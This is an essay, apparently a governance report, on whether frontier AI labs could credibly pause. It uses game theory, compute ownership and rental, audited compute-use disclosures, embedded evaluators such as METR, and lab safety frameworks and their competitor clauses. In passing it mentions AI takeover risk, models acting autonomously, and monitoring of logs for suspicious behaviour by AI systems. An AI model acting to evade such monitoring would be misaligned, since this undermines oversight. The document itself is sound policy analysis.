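In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain an advantage by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take its promise to fight seriously. By the same reasoning, a lab's promise to stop is more believable if the lab has made it hard to start again. Handing back rented machines makes restarting harder, but the machines may go to the rivals the lab wants to reassure.

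A lab that keeps its machines can resume quickly, which weakens an unconditional promise to stop but strengthens a conditional one, such as "We will stay paused for as long as you do." That promise implies a threat to race if the other side races, and rivals will believe the threat more readily if the lab still has the machines to carry it out.

Economists have studied how capacity makes threats believable. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980) models an established firm that builds a factory before a competitor decides whether to enter its market. Once the firm has paid for the factory, producing more costs it relatively little, so the competitor has to expect high output and low prices if it enters. The competitor would have more reason to doubt the same threat from a firm that had not yet built the factory. In Dixit's model, the firm never builds capacity it leaves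 idle, but *Holding Idle Capacity to Deter Entry* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) shows that, with a different pattern of demand, a firm may profit from holding spare capacity purely as a deterrent.

A paused lab's idle chips resemble Dixit's factory. The lab has already paid for them, or must pay under a take-or-pay contract whether or not it uses them, so using them again costs little more than the electricity. A renter with a firm reservation can therefore threaten to resume just as an owner can, until the reservation ends. An owner that has rented its machines out, as SpaceX has with Colossus 1, cannot make that threat until the tenant leaves.

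A lab needs more than machines to resume. If it has moved its researchers to other projects, it has to move them back, and a new pre-training run takes weeks or months. But a lab that stopped only its training runs might progress faster after the pause than before it. If its researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, the unused improvements build up, and its models could improve in a sudden burst when training restarts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a "software overhang" and adds that others could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

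Rivals may also find a growing stock of idle chips alarming. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this danger on a much larger scale. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China to pause progress in AI software while both countries keep building data centres. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway AI-driven research about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, that research would go 25 times faster than it would have gone before the build-up. This would tempt each side to break the deal first, for fear that the other was about to.

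A few months of idleness at one lab would build up much less unused compute. But the same reasoning applies to an owner that keeps accepting new chips and stores them unused. This prevents displacement, but each month of deliveries could let the lab resume with more compute. A rival might reasonably prefer that the lab cancel its orders, even if the rival didn't hope to buy the chips itself.

### A pause as a repeated game

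Suppose two labs each decide every month whether to pause or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one races in secret while the other pauses, the cheat gets 4 and the honest lab gets 0. Over a single month this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each lab would race.

This can change if the labs face the same choice every month. Suppose each lab pauses until it discovers that the other is racing, and then races for good. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. A lab with a δ of 0.9 values 3 points next month as much as 2.7 points now. δ is lower if the lab is impatient or thinks the race could end soon.

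An honest lab gets 3 every month. If cheating takes L months to come to light, a cheat gets 4 for L months and 1 from then on. Weighted by δ, that is worth the same as a steady monthly payoff of:

4 × (1 − δ^L) + 1 × δ^L = 4 − 3δ^L

Pausing is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^L, which means δ^L ≥ 1/3.

Displacement makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the cheat can rent the machines the honest lab has given up, and this raises the cheat's payoff from 4 to 5. The steady equivalent of cheating becomes 5 − 4δ^L, and the pause holds only if δ^L ≥ 1/2.

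| Months before cheating comes to light | Lowest δ at which the pause holds, no displacement | Lowest δ, with displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With a δ of 0.9, the labs can trust each other if cheating is discovered within about ten months. That limit falls to about six and a half months if the cheating lab can rent the other lab's machines.

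A lab that gave up its machines cannot punish a cheating rival until it replaces them. Suppose cheating takes four months to discover and the honest lab then needs three months to find new machines. The cheating lab gets its high payoff for seven months instead of four, so the condition becomes δ^7 ≥ 1/2, and δ has to be at least 0.91. If the honest lab had kept its machines, 0.84 would have been enough. The lower threshold depends on holding the machines, which a firm lease allows as well as ownership does.

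A lab that kept its chips can start cheating on a pause without going to suppliers, who would notice if a lab that had given up its chips came back for more. Two owners that pause together can therefore punish each other quickly, but they can also cheat more quietly than two renters that have returned their machines.

The threat in this game is at least believable, because a lab that knows its rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by staying paused. Plan A relies on each country making a harsher threat, to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a country would carry out this threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres too.

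Real labs differ from the labs in the game in ways that mostly make trust harder. The game's payoffs stay the same every month, but a real lab that raced in secret for four months might get so far ahead that nothing its rival did afterwards would matter. There are also at least five leading labs, and any of them could cheat. The AI Futures Project suggests that once every lab trusts the same outside assessments of risk, labs could slow down in small steps, each step a response to the one before. It calls this arrangement "very fragile" because one company could restart the race. Small steps do limit what a lab can lose by going first.

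### What outsiders can see

The delay L depends on how well outsiders can follow what a lab does with its compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is suited to checking because inspectors can measure a machine's speed, memory and connections to other machines, and because only a few companies have enough computing power to matter.

From a distance, though, outsiders can estimate a lab's compute only roughly. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is so wide that DeepMind could have stopped using a third of its machines and still been within it. Proportionally, the range for Meta's lab is even wider, while OpenAI's is narrower. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, outsiders also have to guess how much of the parent company's compute the lab uses. SpaceXAI, which owns its compute, has the narrowest range of the five, so owned compute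 is not always hard to estimate. None of these estimates would reveal a six-week pause, because they cover how much compute a lab has, not what it is running.

If a lab rents its compute, its supplier is better placed to check whether it has paused. The supplier knows which machines the lab has reserved and can measure how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. A big pre-training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so the supplier would probably notice when the run stopped. It would have more trouble telling whether the chips had moved to safety research or to experiments for the next run.

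No single supplier can see all of Anthropic's compute use. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, so it could stop research on Amazon's machines and continue it on Google's, which would look like a pause to Amazon. To confirm a real pause, all the large suppliers would have to compare records, but their contracts may forbid them to disclose information about a customer.

Some of these suppliers are also rivals. If Anthropic paused, Google could check part of the claim from its own data centres, but Anthropic could not do the same for a pause by DeepMind, because the records would stay inside Google, the company making the claim. Google's electricity suppliers and chip manufacturers know something about its capacity, but they cannot tell whether it is being used for AI research or for advertising systems.

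Owners and renters can both avoid the problem by switching the machines off. A data centre that has shut down uses very little electricity, and nobody has to work out which jobs count as research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutdowns, checked by inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools for verifying what a working data centre does are not ready. A lab that left 100,000 chips off for six weeks, at a cost of $960 million, would have good evidence that those chips were idle, but it would still have to show that it had no other chips running the same work elsewhere.

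Release dates are even easier to observe, but rivals cannot tell from them whether a lab has stopped its research. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that labs agree to leave more time between frontier model releases, and keep the option of speeding up if someone breaks the agreement. It compares this to Cold War arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which the side slightly behind preferred a freeze to a race it might lose badly.

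### Audited disclosure of compute use

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan for showing what a lab's chips are doing while they stay switched on. Dean and Larsen call their four-step method verified compute allocation disclosures.

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours used. For a research job, the log links to the code and datasets. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text the model processed and, for customers' work, whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its source.

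Second, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and has AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company then estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines kept for breakdowns, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use.

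Third, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates the error and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research, so readers can judge whether the label fits. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks required by a California law, SB 53, and moving to something like financial disclosures as soon as possible.

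Fourth, an independent auditor checks the figures.

The proposal illustrates the result with two made-up disclosures:

| Use of compute | Before slowing down | After slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

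By the square-root rule used earlier, the lab in this example would keep about 55% of its research capacity after cutting its research compute by 70%. The actual proposal, a 15% cap from January 2027, would leave it about 48%. In a version for the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI does the research, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. A lab that adopted the cap alone would slow its own research but not its rivals'.

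Under this plan, a lab that slows down moves its chips mainly to paying customers instead of leaving them idle. This only slightly reduces the threat that idle chips pose, because the lab could move them back to research within days unless it had promised them to customers.

The paper that proposes this method acknowledges most of its weaknesses. It says the basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%, which by the square-root rule would give it about 18% more research capacity than it admitted. A rival could probably tolerate that, but the same error would matter more in a full pause, where the permitted share is zero.

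Classifying computing jobs is one of the hardest parts. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and a company could mislabel jobs without telling an outright lie. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested getting around this by making companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on compute set aside for safety. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for the chips and share the benefits with all its competitors. But a company might also keep its best models and methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

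A company could also have the research done elsewhere. For example, it might pay another firm to generate training data on chips that no report would list as the company's own. Lifland regards hidden compute as the way to cheat on almost any pause that leaves some chips running, so auditors have to verify how many machines a company has as well as how it uses them. A lab that rents its machines is easier to audit, because its suppliers' invoices provide a list that the lab didn't write. For a lab that owns its machines, the auditor would have to build that list from chip purchases, deliveries and electricity bills. The list would also have to cover the parent company's other businesses, since Google could move a research job to machines assigned to advertising.

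Larsen and Dean published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Their claim that competitors could trust a lab whose disclosures are audited is plausible, but when they wrote, no lab had tested it on a sceptical rival.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a different step by letting outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can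 require METR to remove information in categories they agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

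Amodei wants such evaluators to examine a company's training processes as well as its finished models. To check a pause, a team with this access could ask researchers what they were working on, look for training runs in internal systems and notice if a project continued under another name. It is less certain whether rivals would learn enough from the team's reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first publications from inside Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. A pause would raise the same problem, because the most convincing evidence that a lab had stopped a promising line of research would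 reveal what that research was.

Rivals would therefore have to rely on METR's word. They have some reason to, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and its word would be much less credible if it never did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

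Critics doubt that this independence will last. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also argued in September that a company which reserves the right to remove information has already failed on safety. METR's heavily redacted assessment in November lent his objection some support, although METR could describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

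Evaluators could check a pause more reliably if they also had the compute logs. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access, from public information up to devices that record the traffic between chips. METR's access at Anthropic is towards the upper end, but its published work so far covers risk and the speed of research, not how the company divides its chips. Anthropic treats information about compute as commercially sensitive and gives the public the evaluators' conclusions instead of the figures. Both labs also rent their compute. If a lab's parent company owned the compute, evaluators would need access to the parent's data centres, where the lab's machines may sit next to those of other businesses, and the parent might be more reluctant to allow that.

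### Whether a lone pause would move anyone

Even if rivals believe that a lab has paused, they may not change what they do. In a 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one because less cautious developers would carry on.

Some writers on AI safety forums replied that this ignores how a pause would affect other people's decisions. One of them imagined Anthropic stopping capabilities research for three months, putting all its resources into safety, inviting outsiders to verify this and asking the other labs to join. The writer argued that this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if others did, and that politicians would find the danger harder to dismiss if a company was giving up money over it. The writer pointed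 to Anthropic's decision earlier in the year to hold back its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. That is some evidence that governments notice restraint, but it doesn't show that a rival lab would halt its research.

Other forum writers thought a lone pause had very little chance of spreading and that a lab could use the tactic only once. Several said everything would depend on the evidence. If a lab stopped without showing what had frightened it, people would look for other motives, as some did when OpenAI paused in August. But publishing the details might teach others how to build the dangerous system. One commenter proposed having outside evaluators review the evidence and then present it to the other labs and to governments. Another suggested a confidential system in which chief executives could register their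 willingness to discuss a pause and would learn of each other's interest only if at least two had registered. That would let a lab find out, before it stopped, whether anyone would follow.

In the repeated game, if one lab pauses for good whatever happens, its rival gets 4 a month by racing and 3 by joining the pause, so it has no selfish reason to join. If the lab will resume unless the rival joins, the rival can expect its payoff from racing to fall to 1, which makes joining more attractive. On these payoffs, a lab that hopes its rival will join should make its pause conditional and keep the machines it would need to resume.

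Optimists on the forums think a pause would change the payoffs themselves. Suppose the evidence convinces the rival that racing alone is so dangerous that its payoff is 2 instead of 4. The rival now prefers to pause as long as the other lab stays paused, and mainly fears that the other lab will start again. Reassuring the rival is then more useful than threatening to resume, and the ability to restart overnight becomes a handicap. A lab that owns its chips could reduce that handicap by promising them to customers for a year, or by letting an outside body control the power supply. A lab that rents them would have to check that its contracts allowed it to do the same.

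The game also gives a rough idea of how likely a rival must be to join for a pause to be worth trying. Suppose a lab pauses alone for T months and gets 0 a month instead of 1. With probability p its rival then joins, and both get 3 a month from then on. Otherwise the lab resumes and both get 1. The pause is worth trying if δ^T × (1 + 2p) ≥ 1. With a δ of 0.9, p must be at least 12% for a two-month pause and 44% for a six-month pause. If the lab gave up its machines and needed three months to replace them after a failed attempt, the threshold for the two-month pause would rise to 22%.

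These figures are based on the assumption that a lab can return to an equal race after a failed attempt, which may be too optimistic if its rival has used the time to pull ahead. They also leave out any benefit to the rest of the world. But they support short, conditional pauses by labs that keep their machines. A lab would lose less by trying one of these than by making the long pause, as a moral gesture, that both sides on the forums mostly had in mind.

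Labs may also find it legally easier to answer each other's pauses than to agree on one. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will need government support. Competition law generally treats an agreement between rivals to limit production more harshly than separate decisions to do so. A lab that stops on its own, publishes audited figures and waits to see what others do has made no agreement, although regulators might still object if its announcement looked like an invitation to collude.

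## What safety frameworks promise if rivals do not stop

A lab that wants its rivals to believe in a conditional pause can publish the conditions in advance. Most leading labs have done something like this in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and when the lab will hold back. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

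A safety framework may set a danger threshold that requires the lab to stop, for example if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the lab has no adequate safeguards. It may also include a competitor clause, which lets the lab go ahead if rivals do so without similar safeguards. A lab whose framework has only a danger threshold has promised to stop even if its rivals do not. A competitor clause makes that promise also depend on what rivals do and on how much the lab can find out about them.

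A lab that rents its compute and expects a careless rival to take it over during a pause has more reason to want a way out of a promise to pause than a lab that owns its compute and can leave it idle. If labs had this worry when they wrote their safety frameworks, the owners should have made firmer promises than the renters.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) announced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to create biological weapons or a model causing destruction by acting on its own. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them.

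The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund point out that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to a much more likely situation, in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also press the American government to act.

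Anthropic could also avoid a halt whatever its rivals did. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025, it said it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of protection. These might include blocking some of a model's answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects.

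Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later said the cost had been reasonable. It expected the safeguards for higher levels to be much harder to implement.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise. The main reason given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

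When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that danger thresholds had been far harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. This left Anthropic with a weak case to put to other labs and to governments, which were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a conclusion by RAND, an American research organisation, that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

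Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic faced this temptation by 10 February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold and dropped its commitment to make the case, once a model had crossed it, that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

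None of these reasons concerns compute. Anthropic argued that its rivals would carry on while it stopped, not that they would get its machines.

### When Anthropic says it would delay now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix on competitors. The promises apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

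Anthropic would reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach it if AI progress doubled in speed, or if Anthropic expected it to, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research. If more compute and better methods each normally improve training threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years' normal gain, or 81-fold.

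The table lists what Anthropic promises once it has such a model, depending on what it knows about its competitors. The first promise also applies when Anthropic is about to develop one.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
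| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one such competitor cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |
| Not enough to tell which case applies | To use its best judgment |

If a competitor develops a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay in the meantime.

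Anthropic has thus left itself free to continue in a close race against a less careful rival, the situation where displacement would do most harm. After readers asked, it clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei also said the company could extend its current six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition doesn't mention rivals, but it leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

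The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. They explain the decision in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other labs already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The policy doesn't require this approval for a pause, so on paper Anthropic's management can stop more easily than it can justify going ahead by citing its rivals.

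### Whether the promise already applies

Anthropic may already have met part of the condition in the table's first row. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner also reports a calculation by METR, based on Anthropic's unpublished figures, that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by the summer, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

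It is unclear whether a forecast about the company's overall progress means that Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model. If it does, the promise to delay depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one too. That evidence would be hard to get, because competitors probably guard their forecasts as closely as Anthropic does. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence it kept out of METR's November assessment.

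Meeting the threshold has other consequences that don't depend on competitors, but none of them requires Anthropic to halt anything. The company plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its Risk Reports.

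If Anthropic did delay because it was ahead, displacement could shorten the delay, because the promise lapses once the lead is no longer significant. Suppose Anthropic leads by six months and considers a lead of two months or less insignificant. If its closest rival continues at its usual speed, the promise lasts four months. If that rival takes over all the machines Anthropic frees and does research 63% faster, as in the earlier example of a single close competitor, the promise lasts less than two and a half months. Anthropic could make the promise last longer by keeping its machines.

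### Whether version 3 broke a promise

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause regardless of what other labs did. In a forum discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which described labs delaying development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly describe a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception if other labs were not delaying. But the same explanation discussed escape clauses and presented government policy as more promising than voluntary restraint.

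Anthropic says in its defence that it always intended to revise the policy as it learned more, and that it preferred to admit the problem before reaching the higher levels. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member compared the old policy to tying oneself to the mast, as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Critics could reply that Anthropic dropped the commitment just as the temptation it was meant to guard against arrived.

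In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its promise to halt, because it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing alone and breaking its word. But such a promise matters most when halting becomes difficult, and Anthropic rewrote this one as that time approached. A rival would now have less reason to rely on any similar promise from Anthropic, including the two in the appendix.

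Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to accept it on balance. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have sent a credible warning that might have led others to act. They did not expect a Risk Report that admitted high risks to have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

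But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They considered three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, although they noted that Anthropic was still largely assessing itself. METR's access since October has partly addressed that complaint.

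The case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't settle which lab should stop first. If every lab adopted only Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards, each would keep up with the others, and none would have promised to stop before the rest.

### What the other labs promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks too. The versions described here date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

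OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two danger levels. A model at the High level needed safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needed them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and establish that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

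Outsiders could check OpenAI's clause more easily than Anthropic's, because it depended on what a rival had released rather than on forecasts of what a rival would soon build. But the clause covered the level of safeguards, and OpenAI did not specify whether it could also use the clause to end a halt.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required the company to prepare a response plan when a model came close to what it calls a critical capability level. The company would release a model that had reached such a level only after its governance bodies approved a case that the model was safe. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. This exception was broader than OpenAI's because it did not require a rival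 to release something dangerous first.

Meta made the bluntest promise in its February 2025 framework, saying it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk enough. But the word "uniquely" could work like a competitor clause. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met the definition.

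In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI set limits on its models' test results, such as how often they lied or answered dangerous questions. It said it might temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, but it made no general promise to stop training at a given level of capability.

| Company and version | Trigger | Action promised | Effect of rivals' conduct | Who decides | Compute freed by a halt |
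|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Highly capable model | Delay development and deployment | Determines whether the promise applies and when it ends | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release, or a halt to development at the Critical level | A rival's unsafe release may lower the requirements | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Not mentioned |
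| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability level | Response plan, and no release without an approved safety case | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures | Internal councils | Not mentioned |
| Meta, February 2025 | Model uniquely enables a catastrophe | Stop development | A similar model from a rival could mean Meta's is no longer unique | Senior managers | Not mentioned |
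| xAI, August 2025 | Failed tests, or a serious risk of catastrophe | More safeguards, possibly a temporary shutdown | Test limits do not depend on rivals | Staff assigned to each risk | Not mentioned |

### Whether owners promise more than renters

As a group, the labs that own their compute did not promise more than the labs that rent it. Meta, which owns its compute, and OpenAI, which rents, both promised to halt development at their highest danger level. Google, the largest owner, gave itself the widest exception for rivals' conduct. xAI, also an owner, promised the least about training.

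Five companies are too few for a proper comparison, but the histories of individual companies also help. Anthropic mostly rented its compute both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, so a change in ownership cannot explain the withdrawal. Google owned its machines throughout. In its first framework, in May 2024, it said it might put further development on hold if safeguards were not ready in time, but it later stressed that its measures might depend on what others did.

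A lab's distance from the threshold explains more. In 2023 Anthropic was promising to stop at capability levels that seemed some way off, so the promise constrained it little. By February 2026 it could barely rule out having reached one of them. The same explanation fits Meta, which trailed the leading labs in early 2025. A lab in that position can safely promise to stop at a danger level its competitors will probably reach first, especially if the promise covers only models that are uniquely dangerous.

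Market position also affects what a lab thinks a pause would achieve. Amodei argues that the leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Similarly, Anthropic's policy makes its firmest promise for the case in which the company is clearly ahead.

Leaders' public views do not reliably predict what their companies commit to. Elon Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but xAI's framework includes no such pause. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They agreed on this even though Anthropic rents its compute and Google DeepMind's parent company owns its own.

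None of the five companies addresses the compute that a halt would free. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. It could add one about compute that applies whatever rivals do, such as keeping its reserved machines during any delay, not subletting them to other frontier labs, and publishing how it used them. Anthropic would need compute contracts that allowed this, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who already reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, could check that they do. Google or Meta could make the same promise without asking a supplier, but neither has done so in these texts.

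### What the law adds

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company can change its framework but must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about how the company follows its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

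SB 53 therefore makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding while they remain in its framework, but it does not require any company to promise a pause. A lab that relied on a competitor clause in its framework would be following the framework, and one that removed a promise to pause could comply by explaining why, as Anthropic did in February. The fine is also small enough that a company would probably worry more about bad publicity. At the rents of late November 2026, $1 million would have paid for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example for about an hour.

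The law may not directly cover the promises in Anthropic's appendix. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. If the promises to delay are only in the voluntary policy, California probably could not fine Anthropic for breaking them, though it might act if Anthropic made misleading statements about how it managed the risks.

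Securities law gives Anthropic another reason to be truthful, because investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Shareholders could sue over a false statement about risk, but such a lawsuit could not make Anthropic keep a promise to pause.

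The European Union comes closer to requiring a halt. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed that chapter in 2025, and Meta refused. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so a regulator would mostly check whether the company had applied its own standard properly.

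Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic's problem was collective action, it should push harder for stronger regulation. In October, safety advocates attacked a leaked draft of Anthropic's first attempt, a bill they thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. By the end of November, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

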